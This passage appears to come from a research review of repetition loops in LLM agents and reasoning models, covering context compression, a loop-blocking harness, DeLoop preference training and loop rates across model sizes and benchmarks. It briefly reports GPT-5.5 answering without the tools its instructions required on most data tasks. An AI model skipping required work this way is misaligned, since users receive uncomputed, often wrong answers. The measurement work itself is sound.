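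Skill at the task doesn't explain the looping rates either. In the WebShop and Grid experiments by Luo and colleagues, the model that did better at a task also looped less. But on CodeGym with full history, the 14B model solved 22 percentage points more of the tasks than the 8B model without looping less. Under compression, Qwen3.5-9B, from the next Qwen generation, solved 49.7% of the tasks, about twice as many as Qwen3-8B, yet it looped in 54.7% of all tasks. Its longer runs, averaging 19 steps, explain part of this high rate.

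### What happens when the record disappears

Compression nearly doubled the 8B model's loop rate. To test why, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 histories, drawn from 253 tasks, that each ended just before Qwen3-8B had to choose an action. They made two versions of each history, one with the agent's latest completed call and its result, and one with only that record deleted. They then sampled the next action eight times from each version without continuing the run.

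The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing. Because the histories differed only in that record, deleting it must have caused the increase. The sample mixed runs that looped at some point with runs that never did in a fixed ratio, but weighting the two groups by how common they are still gives a difference of 44 percentage points.

Most of these repeats are calls that made sense the first time and would still make sense if there were no record of them. In its comparison of useless repeats and reasonable retries, the team also altered the history at the 150 points where the agent had looped. When the team cut the history off before the call's first execution, the model chose that call in 73.7% of samples. Adding a note that the model had proposed the call but not run it left the figure at 73.9%. Immediately after the first execution,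 the figure fell to 4.9%. It rose to 16.5% by the point where the agent had looped, even though the record was still there, because the record becomes less effective as more history follows it.

The wording of the record makes little difference. In another set of 150 looping points, the model repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the action and its result, and 16.5% with the same statement inside the summary, compared with 43.3% with no record. A summary that mentions the call should therefore prevent most of the extra loops.

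The summaries often failed to do this job. With compression, 57.3% of runs looped. In 25.2% of runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in the context word for word, which is close to the 29.0% of runs that looped with full history. In the other 32.1%, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had already summarized. Compression thus seems to add new loops to those that already occur when the model has the record but does not use it.

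Better records of past steps still left Qwen3-8B's loop rate well above its full-history rate. It looped in 62.7% of runs when summaries included a ledger of actions already tried, slightly more than with the standard summary. The rate was 52.0% with a trace of every executed call and 42.7% with a memory from which the agent could retrieve old steps. Raising the compression threshold to 8,192 tokens gave a loop rate of 51.0%, and lowering it to 2,048 gave 64.7%.

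The choice of harness can therefore affect looping more than a large difference in model size. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, while Qwen3-32B looped in 38.5% with compression, a difference larger than the margin of error.

Compression had similar effects in other models and environments. The three Gemini models that Chen and colleagues ran with and without compression also looped more with compressed histories. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications that an agent operates through code. At 590 points where the harness had compressed the history, they restored the state of the applications and let the agent continue from either the recent raw history or the summary. With the summary, the share of first actions that hit an error rose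 by about 11 percentage points, and the share that repeated an earlier call rose by 3. The increase in repeats was larger at the second action. They counted repeated calls without considering the results, so some may have been useful retries.

In AppWorld, an agent can recover information that has dropped out of its context by querying the applications again, but this takes extra steps. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports such extra steps in AppWorld runs of MiniMax-M3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and attributes them to agents trying to rebuild what they had lost. Compression made success less consistent from run to run, and had less effect on whether agents could complete a task at all.

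Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. It looped in 44.0% of CodeGym runs with full history and 43.7% with compression, so losing the history is evidently not the main cause of its loops. The model is about the same size as the Qwen3 model that compression harmed most.

### Why compression hurt the smallest Qwen3 model most

Compressing the history raised the loop rate by 28.3 points at 8B, 9.6 points at 14B and 12.5 points at 32B. The 8B model's increase exceeds each of the others by more than the margin of error for this comparison, about 11 points. The larger models' advantage is thus mostly that they loop less when the history is compressed.

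One explanation is that they write better summaries, and another is that they make better use of them. The probes don't show which is right, because the team ran them only on Qwen3-8B.

Another possible explanation for the larger models' results is that less of their history was compressed. Under compression, a task produced about 23,900 tokens of text with the 8B model, 13,300 with the 14B and 11,400 with the 32B. That is about 1,600 tokens per step for the 8B model and between 840 and 870 for the other two. If the history fills up at those rates, the 8B model reaches the 4,096-token threshold, which was the same for every model, after about three steps and the larger models reach it after about five. The 8B model would therefore have lost its records sooner and more often.

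The increases in looping match this pattern well, since the two larger models wrote similar amounts per step and had similar increases. However, three models are too few to establish the link, and the token counts may include text that the harness never put into the history. Compressing every model's history after the same number of steps would be an easy way to test the explanation. Having one model write the summaries for all three would separate the effect of a summary's quality from the effect of a model's ability to use it.

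The three models may differ in training as well as size. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba put its flagship models through four stages of post-training and distilled smaller ones from larger ones.

### A blocker hides the loops

A harness can prevent repeated calls without any change to the model. Chen and colleagues built a blocker that, when the agent repeats a call, returns the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again. With it, the share of Qwen3-8B runs that executed a loop fell from 57.3% to 5.7%.

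The blocker hardly changed the model's own behavior. The model proposed a call it had already run in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it. These figures are higher than the loop rate because they include repeats that could have returned something new. With the blocker, runs averaged 14.7 steps instead of 15.0 and used slightly more tokens, and the success rate was about the same (25.3% versus 25.1%). The model still had to write out every call that the blocker refused, so blocking reduced tool use but not the model's work.

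The agent would therefore seem almost never to loop if only executed calls were logged, even though it proposed repeated calls in most tasks in the same runs. More random sampling was also no substitute for changing the model. Qwen3-8B looped in 63.3% of runs at temperature 0.7, so greedy decoding does not seem to have caused its loops.

### Training a model on its own loops

The team's training method, called DeLoop, changes what the model proposes. It needs no correct answers and no human labels, because the rule that counts loops also finds the training examples:

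1. The agent works through training tasks with compression on, and a program flags each looping action.
2. For each one, the program searches the rest of the run for the first action that is neither a looping action nor the same call again. If the agent never broke out of the loop, the program discards the case.
3. The program stores the history from just before the looping action together with the two actions. The looping action becomes the rejected choice, and the later action becomes the preferred one.
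4. The team trains the model to favor the preferred choice given that history.

In the run with the grid of servers, the rejected choice is searching again for an unmarked server, and the preferred choice is marking the server that the earlier search had already found. Pairs can come from runs that failed their task, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs used for Qwen3-8B did.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse responses. Write x for the history, y⁺ for the preferred action and y⁻ for the looping one. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an action, and π₀ the probability that the original model gave to it. Training reduces the loss

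L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x))])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.05, sets how strongly the loss responds to a given change. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the looping action, compared with the original model. It can fall even if both actions become less likely, as long as the looping action's probability drops more.

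This happened in training, according to the logs. The average log-probability of the preferred action fell from −44.0 to −51.1, a drop of 7.1, while that of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6, a drop of 92.0. The bracketed term in the formula is therefore 84.9, and multiplying it by β gives about 4.2. The model mainly learned to avoid the looping action and did not become more likely to produce the preferred one.

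Most of the reduction in looping came from contrasting the preferred action with the looping one. Qwen3-8B still looped in 37.7% of runs when the team trained it only to imitate the preferred actions. Training on random pairs of actions from the same runs did not reduce looping. On a separate set of 128 tasks, the loop rate was 66.1% before training and 69.5% after training on random pairs, but it fell to 9.4% after the same number of training updates on about a thousand pairs from real loops.

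### Results at each size

| Model | Training pairs | Loop rate | Task success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8,000 | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% (+0.8 points) | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,331 | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% (+7.2 points) | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,244 | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% (+7.1 points) | 13.5 → 8.8 |

Training cut the 8B model's loop rate by 51 points, far more than the 19-point gap between it and the untrained 32B model. A trained 8B model can therefore loop much less than an untrained model four times its size from the same family, so small size does not set a fixed minimum loop rate.

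After training, the smallest model, 8B, looped least, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size because it was trained on more than three times as many pairs as the larger models. With only 2,000 pairs, the 8B model's loop rate was still 34.5%. When the 14B model was trained on the 8B model's 8,000 pairs, its loop rate fell to 9.3%, lower than with its own smaller set, but its task success did not improve.

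After training, the 8B model almost stopped looping but solved hardly any more tasks. It also took less than a third as many steps, which could explain some of the drop in looping, and the team checked for this in two ways. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the share with a loop fell from 69.1% to 29.2%. Between the fifth and ninth steps, the share of looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1%. Training therefore reduced looping at a given length, but the trained model still looped in far more of the 11-to-20-step runs than its overall rate of 6.1% suggests.

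Much of the remaining improvement came from answering sooner. At 250 points where the untrained model had looped in earlier runs, training raised the share of cases in which the model submitted a final answer from 3.6% to 24.0%, while the share in which it took the recorded way out of the loop stayed at about 20%. On the 164 tasks where the trained model tended to answer within four steps, it was right 30.1% of the time after an average of 2.7 steps. The untrained model was right equally often on those tasks but took an average of 13.0 steps.

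The same tendency can go too far. With a higher learning rate, which makes each training update larger, the 8B model looped in only 0.7% of runs, but it averaged just 1.6 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3%. An agent that takes so few steps has little chance to loop, so a loop rate near zero is only a good result if the agent still completes its tasks.

The 14B and 32B models gained more from the steps they saved, with success rates rising by about 7 points each. That is slightly less than the 8-point margin of error for separate sets of tasks, but the true margin is smaller because the models attempted the same tasks before and after training. The gains were also nearly as large as the drops compression had caused, 8.9 points at 14B and 9.0 at 32B. A plausible explanation is that the larger models could solve more tasks when they stopped wasting steps, while the 8B model often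 lacked the ability to use the steps it saved. With full history, where compression could not have been the problem, training still cut the 32B model's loop rate from 25.0% to 11.7% and raised its success rate from 46.3% to 51.3%.

The benefits were uneven outside CodeGym. After training on pairs from several environments, the share of AppWorld tasks in which Qwen3-8B looped fell from 73.7% to 40.9%. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, it fell only from 96.5% to 83.5%, and the model solved almost no tasks before or after training.

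On ALFWorld, training on CodeGym pairs alone lowered Qwen3-32B's loop rate from 64.9% to 54.5% and raised its success rate from 33.6% to 42.5%. Before training, Qwen3-32B looped more often than Qwen3-8B, which looped in 55.2% of tasks. With 134 games, a gap of 10 points is within the margin of error, and the two models may have run under different settings. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that the decline in looping with model size on CodeGym carries over to ALFWorld.

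## Looping in very large frontier models

The largest models in *TIDE* almost never loop in its five text environments. This is only weak evidence that size reduces looping, because the study doesn't compare any of them with a smaller model of known size from the same family. However, models of the same class loop often in other tests, mostly on tasks that are long or hard for them.

### Near-zero ratios in text environments

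Each cell gives the Loop Ratio, followed by the share of tasks solved in parentheses.

| Model | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | Sudoku | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% (98%) | 0.0% (97%) | 0.1% (93%) | 0.0% (81%) | 0.0% (41%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% (100%) | 0.0% (96%) | 0.0% (95%) | 0.0% (84%) | 0.1% (38%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% (99%) | 1.0% (97%) | 0.6% (97%) | 0.3% (79%) | 0.2% (35%) |
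| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% (100%) | 0.2% (100%) | 0.1% (99%) | 0.0% (81%) | 0.0% (43%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.0% (100%) | 0.7% (99%) | 0.0% (97%) | 9.5% (51%) | 9.2% (26%) |

The loop ratios of the two DeepSeek models and the two Google Gemini models never exceed 1.0%. In WebShop, 500 runs of up to 15 turns contain at most 7,500 actions, so a ratio that rounds to 0.0% means at most three loop actions.

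*TIDE* describes these four models as extremely large and presents their results alongside its within-family comparisons, but they cannot be compared by size in the same way. Google does not disclose the size of its Gemini models, and the study included no small DeepSeek model. The four models were also trained differently from the smaller ones, which could itself reduce looping. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro are the closest to a within-family comparison, and Pro never has the higher ratio. But the largest gap between them, 0.8 points in FrozenLake, corresponds to at most 24 actions, which a single stuck run could produce.

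Three of the environments, BlocksWorld, FrozenLake and Sudoku, were also too easy to show much about what these models do when their first plan fails. The four models together failed only 29 of 1,200 runs in them.

Easy tasks don't explain the low Loop Ratios in WebShop, because the same models failed more than half the time there. However, a WebShop run ends with a purchase, so an agent can fail without looping by buying the wrong product. Much smaller models had equally low ratios. GLM-4 32B had a Loop Ratio of 0.1% in WebShop and 0.0% in ALFWorld, although it solved only 25% and 38% of the tasks, respectively. A model therefore doesn't need to be very large or very successful to have a ratio near zero in these two environments.

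The fifth model in the table, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is a clear exception to the idea that very large models don't loop. It has about 120 billion parameters, more than any model in *TIDE*'s five small-large pairs, though as a mixture-of-experts model it uses only a fraction of them for each token. In ALFWorld and WebShop it looped more than the larger model of every pair. *TIDE*'s efficiency scores also imply that gpt-oss-120b's successful WebShop runs were slow, averaging about nine turns compared with about five for GLM-4 32B, which solved nearly as many tasks.

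In the three puzzles, gpt-oss-120b solved at least 97% of the tasks and hardly looped. It looped on tasks where it had to gather information along the way. *TIDE* concludes that strong internal reasoning doesn't automatically produce effective actions.

### Phones and desktop computers

Loops are much more common in the screenshot-agent logs that *TIDE* analyzed. Besides AndroidWorld and OSWorld, these logs cover WindowsAgentArena, a set of tasks in Microsoft Windows. A dash means the study gives no result.

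| Agent | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 6.8% | – | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | – | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 32.6% | – | 19.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4o with ScaleCUA-7B | – | 36.8% | – |

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion total parameters, looped more than four times as much as InternVL3.5, with 30 billion, in the two environments where the study has results for both models. It was also the better agent. On AndroidWorld, its efficiency score, which rewards solving tasks early, was 43.2 out of 100, compared with 12.4 for InternVL3.5. In WindowsAgentArena, Qwen3-VL also looped more than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an earlier and smaller Alibaba model. The models differ in much besides size, so these comparisons don't show that size caused the extra looping.

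Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a looping rate of 1.4% on OSWorld and 21.6% on WindowsAgentArena. Its size was the same in both, so the difference must come from the tasks or the setup. Its efficiency score was 8.4 on OSWorld and 0.0 on WindowsAgentArena, meaning that it solved practically nothing on the latter.

In the OSWorld agent with the highest ratio, GPT-4o decides what to do and a 7-billion-parameter model finds the right spot on the screen. Clicks made up 47% of the agent's loop actions, so the small model may be responsible for many of them. Using a large model for planning can't prevent loops caused by repeated misclicks.

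Some of the loops counted on screens may not be real. The counting program matches screenshots only approximately, so it could miss a small change such as a newly ticked box. This would inflate the ratios for all the agents, but it would hardly explain why one model's ratio is fifteen times as high in one environment as in another.

### Gemini models in long tool-use runs

Gemini models looped often on CodeGym, the benchmark Chen and colleagues used to compare three sizes of Qwen3. The team ran three newer Gemini models on the same 300 tasks in the same harness, once each with the full history. Google sells Gemini in tiers, from the cheap Flash-Lite through Flash to Pro, the most capable.

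The team also ran each model with a harness that summarized the history once it passed 1,400 tokens. The tasks that triggered summarization were the longer ones for that model. The table splits the results of the full-history runs into these tasks and the rest, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | All tasks | Longer tasks | Remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 40.8% of 191 | 22% of 109 |
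| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 46.5% of 226 | 20% of 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 33.1% of 139 | 11% of 161 |

The loop rate doesn't fall with every step up in tier. Pro looped clearly less than Flash and Flash-Lite, but Flash looped slightly more than Flash-Lite, though the difference is within the margin of error of about 8 points. Flash-Lite is also from version 3.5, while the other two are from version 3.1. A newer training recipe could have offset its smaller size, if the tiers differ in size at all.

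The Gemini models did not loop clearly less often than the much smaller Qwen3 models. With full history, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 26.0%. Gemini 3.1 Flash's rate was 11 percentage points higher than Qwen3-8B's, which is more than the margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less often than Qwen3-32B, but the difference was within the margin of error. The Gemini models were still better at the tasks. Even Flash-Lite solved 57.0% of them with full history, compared with 31.7% for Qwen3-8B.

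All three models looped about two to three times as often on their longer tasks. A separate run determined which tasks counted as longer, so a loop in the full-history run could not have put a task in that group. Part of the difference reflects run length.

Pro's shorter runs probably also help explain its low overall looping rate. Its history passed 1,400 tokens on fewer than half the tasks, compared with three quarters for Flash. Among longer tasks, the difference between Pro and Flash-Lite is within the margin of error, although the two models' sets of longer tasks are not the same.

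Compressing the context by summarizing the history also raised Pro's loop rate, from 33.1% to 61.9% on its 139 longer tasks. The rate rose from 46.5% to 65.5% for Flash and from 40.8% to 47.1% for Flash-Lite, so Pro, the top tier, had the largest increase.

### Wikipedia games at three difficulties

Ziomek and colleagues' Wikipedia game (February 2026) shows how looping changes with difficulty. In this game, a loop is any second visit to a page, and the recovery rate is the share of games containing a loop that the agent still wins.

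| Model | Difficulty | Games with a loop | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easy | 13% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | Medium | 73% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Medium | 73% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard | 86% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hard | 92% | 12% |

Gemini 3 Pro rarely looped in easy games, and when it did, it usually recovered. In hard games, it nearly always looped and seldom recovered. The model, prompt and click limit were the same in both, so a frontier model's loop rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were.

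For Claude Opus 4.5 in hard games, the paper's main text gives a recovery rate of only 1%, but its appendix gives 12%. The higher figure must be right or nearly right, because Opus won 18% of the hard games but avoided looping in only 8%, so it must have looped and still won in at least 10%.

A low recovery rate in hard games doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is stuck repeating the same few moves. It may break out of its loop but run out of clicks before it wins. Easy games have short routes, so an agent can waste ten clicks and still win comfortably. Revisiting a page can also be a sensible way to back out of a dead end.

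Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, many times as many as Llama 3.3 70B. In the medium games, the two models looped equally often, but Kimi K2 recovered more often, winning 29% of the games in which it looped, compared with 17% for Llama. With about 110 such games for each model, the difference is just above the margin of error of 11 points. The two models come from different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

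### Noticing a loop without leaving it

Ziomek and colleagues also read the written reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in 18 games each, chosen to include three wins and three losses at each difficulty. About two thirds of these games contained a loop, but this isn't an estimate of the normal rate because half the games were deliberately chosen losses. In nearly all the games with a loop, the reasoning included an explicit mention that the model had returned to an earlier page, but the model often kept alternating between neighboring pages anyway.

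In one game, Gemini had to reach the page on the Ionides, a family of art collectors in Britain. At step 9 it was on the Parthenon page and chose Athens, reasoning that the Athens page would lead to the British Museum. At step 15 it was back on the Parthenon page and chose Athens again for the same reason, without mentioning the first attempt. Its reasoning didn't mention the loop until step 26. It then chose Ephesus, another ancient site with links to the museum's collections, and won within the 30-click limit.

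In another failed game, the target was Rojhuwas, a village in the Indian district of Rewari. Gemini reached the page for Rewari within the first seven steps, then moved to Bawal, the subdistrict that contains the village, to look for a list of villages. The village wasn't among the links there, so Gemini returned to Rewari to look for a list on that page. Apart from a few short detours, it alternated between the two pages until it ran out of clicks.

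Each of these choices was reasonable on its own, and the model's knowledge of the village was enough to get it within the right district. But it didn't give up an expectation that the game had already contradicted. The prompt listed every page visited, so missing history didn't cause the loop.

### Recovery in tool-use runs

On CodeGym, frontier models complete many more of their looping runs than small models do. The success rates below are for runs with compressed history, calculated from the failure rates that Chen and colleagues report.

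| Model | Success with a loop | Success without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 49% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 59% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 88% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than half the tasks on which it looped, while Qwen3-8B solved about one in seven. But Pro also did far better in runs without a loop. For every model, runs with a loop succeeded roughly half to two thirds as often as runs without one. Stronger models recover more often mainly because they are better at the tasks in general, and there is only slight evidence that looping reduces their success rate by a smaller proportion.

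The comparison is rough because the harness compressed the history sooner for Gemini than for Qwen3, and the two Qwen3 models worked on other sets of tasks. A run also counts as looping if it contains a single stray repeat, so "recovery" may only mean that the model carried on after a slip.

In *TIDE*'s OSWorld results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears robust to looping. Its efficiency score was 9.0 in runs without a loop and 6.9 in runs with one, while the score of ByteDance's UI-TARS-72B fell from 26.3 to 5.3. *TIDE* calls Claude's robustness exceptional and links it to the smaller share of clicks among its loop actions, 31% compared with about 50% for other agents.

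However, Claude did little better than the others once it had looped. It scored 6.9 in runs with a loop, while the agent that combines GPT-4o with a small model scored 6.6. Claude's score fell less mainly because it was already low in runs without a loop, so the smaller drop is little evidence that a frontier model recovers better.

### Longer data-analysis tasks

Newer models also loop on long office-style tasks, at least when the harness keeps rewriting their memory. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that required finding answers in files, databases, documents and sometimes the web. The agent could take up to 300 steps and make up to 600 model calls per task, far more than in the other studies.

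In an analysis of context compression, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% of runs on tasks of eleven or more. The compression method replaces the history with a short working memory and rewrites that memory after every step, so these figures don't describe GPT-5.5 with its full history.

The study also doesn't define a loop for this comparison. Elsewhere it counts runs in which the agent takes an identical action twice, whatever the result. It separately labels any run with at least 100 model calls a "long loop", a label that measures length as much as repetition.

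On DataClaw, a set of business questions about messy company data, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 calls with the rewritten memory, and none did without it. In one case, the model had to identify which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. It answered in five to seven calls without the rewritten memory, but with it, the model recorded the same answer by the ninth call and then kept verifying it for about 300 more actions.

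GPT-5.5 and its predecessor GPT-5.4 used 81% of their repeated actions to check a result that was still in memory, so forgetting was not the main cause of their loops. The figure was only 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, which mostly repeated actions to fetch information that a rewrite had dropped. Two agents with similar loop rates could therefore need different remedies, such as a rule for when to stop checking or a better memory.

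Sourati and colleagues also tried to predict which runs would loop. In their setting, the task was a much better predictor than the model's previous behavior. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the length of the ordinary agent's run on the same task scored 0.79 and the amount of computation required scored 0.76. The model's usual habits, such as how often it repeated actions without the rewritten memory, scored 0.50.

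Adding a written description of the data to GPT-5.5's prompt prevented most of the increase in long runs caused by rewriting the memory. The share of runs with at least 100 calls rose by 10.7 percentage points without the description and by 1.6 points with it.

With its ordinary history, GPT-5.5 often could not loop because it answered immediately. It used no tools on 54% of the tasks, although its instructions required it to compute answers from the data. Across all seven models, answers given without using a tool were correct in 7% of runs, compared with 44% when the agent had used at least one.

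Gemini 2.5 Flash took an identical action twice in more than a quarter of its runs on these tasks, even with its ordinary history. Its Loop Ratio in *TIDE* was at most 1.0%, but that is a different measure, and these tasks were much harder for it. It scored about 25% on average across the five benchmarks, whereas it solved 97% or more of the puzzles in *TIDE*.

The newest models in the study are GPT-6 Astra and two Anthropic models from September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. With their ordinary history, these three models repeated actions less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash and were far more accurate. But the rewritten memory affected even GPT-6 Astra, raising the share of its runs with an identical repeat by 12 points. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so they provide no loop rates for the strongest current models.

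## Experiments on repeated text in reasoning models

Models also repeat themselves in their written reasoning, before they take any action. Researchers can control experiments on this repetition more tightly than agent runs, because there is no harness or environment and some teams have trained several model sizes on nearly the same data. Larger models usually get stuck in repeated text less often than smaller ones, but training to reduce loops can remove the difference, and some kinds of repetition don't decline with size.

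### Loops on competition mathematics

Pipis and colleagues published their study in December 2025 and have since revised it. They tested nine reasoning models on the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Each model wrote 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with up to 30,000 tokens per response. As defined earlier, a response counted as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

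Two families in the study cover several sizes. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models by training Qwen models on reasoning from its large model R1, and the OpenThinker3 models learned from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. These are the results with greedy decoding:

| Model | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
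| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |

At temperature zero, a model's 20 responses to each problem are nearly identical, so the effective sample size is closer to the 60 problems than to the 1,200 responses. With 60 independent problems per model, the margin of error for the difference between the 1.5B and 32B Qwen models would be about 16 percentage points, far less than the observed difference of 39. The 12-point drop from 7B to 32B would be within its own margin of error. However, the team found the same overall pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

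The trend persists under a stricter threshold. Requiring 60 repeats instead of 20 lowers the rate from 76% to 72% for the 1.5B Qwen model and from 37% to 22% for the 32B model, which widens the gap. A much looser rule, ten repeats of a 10-token sequence, flags 49% of QwQ-32B's responses. The team read the extra cases flagged by this rule and found that nearly all were harmless, such as necessary repetitions of a formula.

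Imitation doesn't easily explain why OpenThinker3-1.5B loops more than its teacher, QwQ-32B, because the teacher rarely loops. The team took the student's response to the problem about pairing letters into words, cut it off where the final loop began, and had both models continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. The team also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for the ideas needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found at least one such idea in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and 1 of the student's 50. The teacher is about 20 times as large as the student, so this comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

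Models loop more often on harder problems. For each model, Pipis and colleagues picked the five problems it solved most often and the five it solved least often at temperature 0.8. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones.

Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models did the opposite. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", so they had more chances to loop on problems they could solve.

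### Size trends in other text experiments

*Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centered models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. It provides a closer test of size because the developers trained six models in nearly the same way. They measured loops on 3,061 prompts, mostly about mathematics and code, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. They counted a response as looping if a piece of text occurred at least four times in a row and the repeats covered at least 60 characters.

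| Model | After instruction tuning | After training against loops | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B, 4B active | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B, 23B active | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

After instruction tuning, looping falls steadily with size among the four dense models. The 36B mixture-of-experts model loops more than the dense 32B model, perhaps because it uses far fewer parameters for each token. But the number of active parameters doesn't fully explain the differences in looping, since the 36B model loops less than the dense 7B model. The 375B model's looping rate is only about one percentage point below the 32B model's, so most of the decline happens at smaller sizes.

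The training against loops came from *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 article by Liquid AI, a company that builds small models. A program finds the token at which the model starts to repeat itself. Training then makes that token less likely than other tokens that already had a reasonable probability there, and leaves the model's other predictions nearly unchanged. In the Jais family, this step and the reinforcement learning that followed removed the size trend, and the smallest final model loops slightly less than the largest.

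Training can also greatly reduce looping without a change in model size. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that the share of looping responses in a 1.2B model fell from 15.74% at an intermediate stage of training to 0.36% at the end of reinforcement learning.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found no significant correlation between model size and looping. They built a benchmark of 700 tasks likely to cause loops, such as calculating square roots to many digits or solving logical paradoxes. They counted repeated digits and repeated sentences separately, which matters for the size trend:

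| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |

The flat total for Qwen3 combines two opposite trends. Statement loops fell by more than half from 8B to 32B, while number loops rose by 7.6 percentage points, and both changes exceed the margin of error. Statement loops, which are closer to what Pipis and colleagues saw on the AIME, declined with size in both families. A larger model may thus be less likely to repeat itself in an argument but no better at completing a long calculation.

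Larger size alone also doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, of the four models it tested, the two most prone to endless loops had 26 and 31 billion parameters.

As with counts of repeated actions, a larger model could lower its rate on all these measures just by rephrasing. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having a model translate each reasoning step into a standard form and then tracking which results the reasoning had already established. In one logic puzzle, Qwen3-8B derived a result again about 20 steps later in entirely different words, and a text-matching rule missed the repetition.

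They compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on three kinds of puzzles. From 1.7B to 8B, the models became about 20% less likely per step to derive a known result again and 18% less likely to recheck one needlessly. The 8B model also built half as often on hypotheses it had already rejected. From 8B to 32B, only this reuse of rejected hypotheses fell further, by about 22%. The early decline therefore reflects more than a change in wording, but it mostly stops at 8B. Most of these repeats were minor and did little harm to the final answer, unlike the endless loops in the AIME study.

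### How errors in learning can cause loops

Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to errors in learning, meaning differences between the behavior in the training data and the behavior the model learns. Reasoning text contains steps that make progress, such as the next line of a proof, and cyclic steps, such as restating a fact or starting over. Restating a fact is easy to learn because the model only has to copy it. The next line of a proof may depend on details that a small model doesn't pick up.

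Suppose that the training data takes an easy cyclic step 30% of the time and the correct next step 70% of the time. There are five possible next steps, each correct in a fifth of all situations, but the student can't tell these situations apart. It therefore has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Write q₀ for the probability it gives to the cyclic step and q₁ to q₅ for the probabilities of the other steps. Training minimizes the average loss

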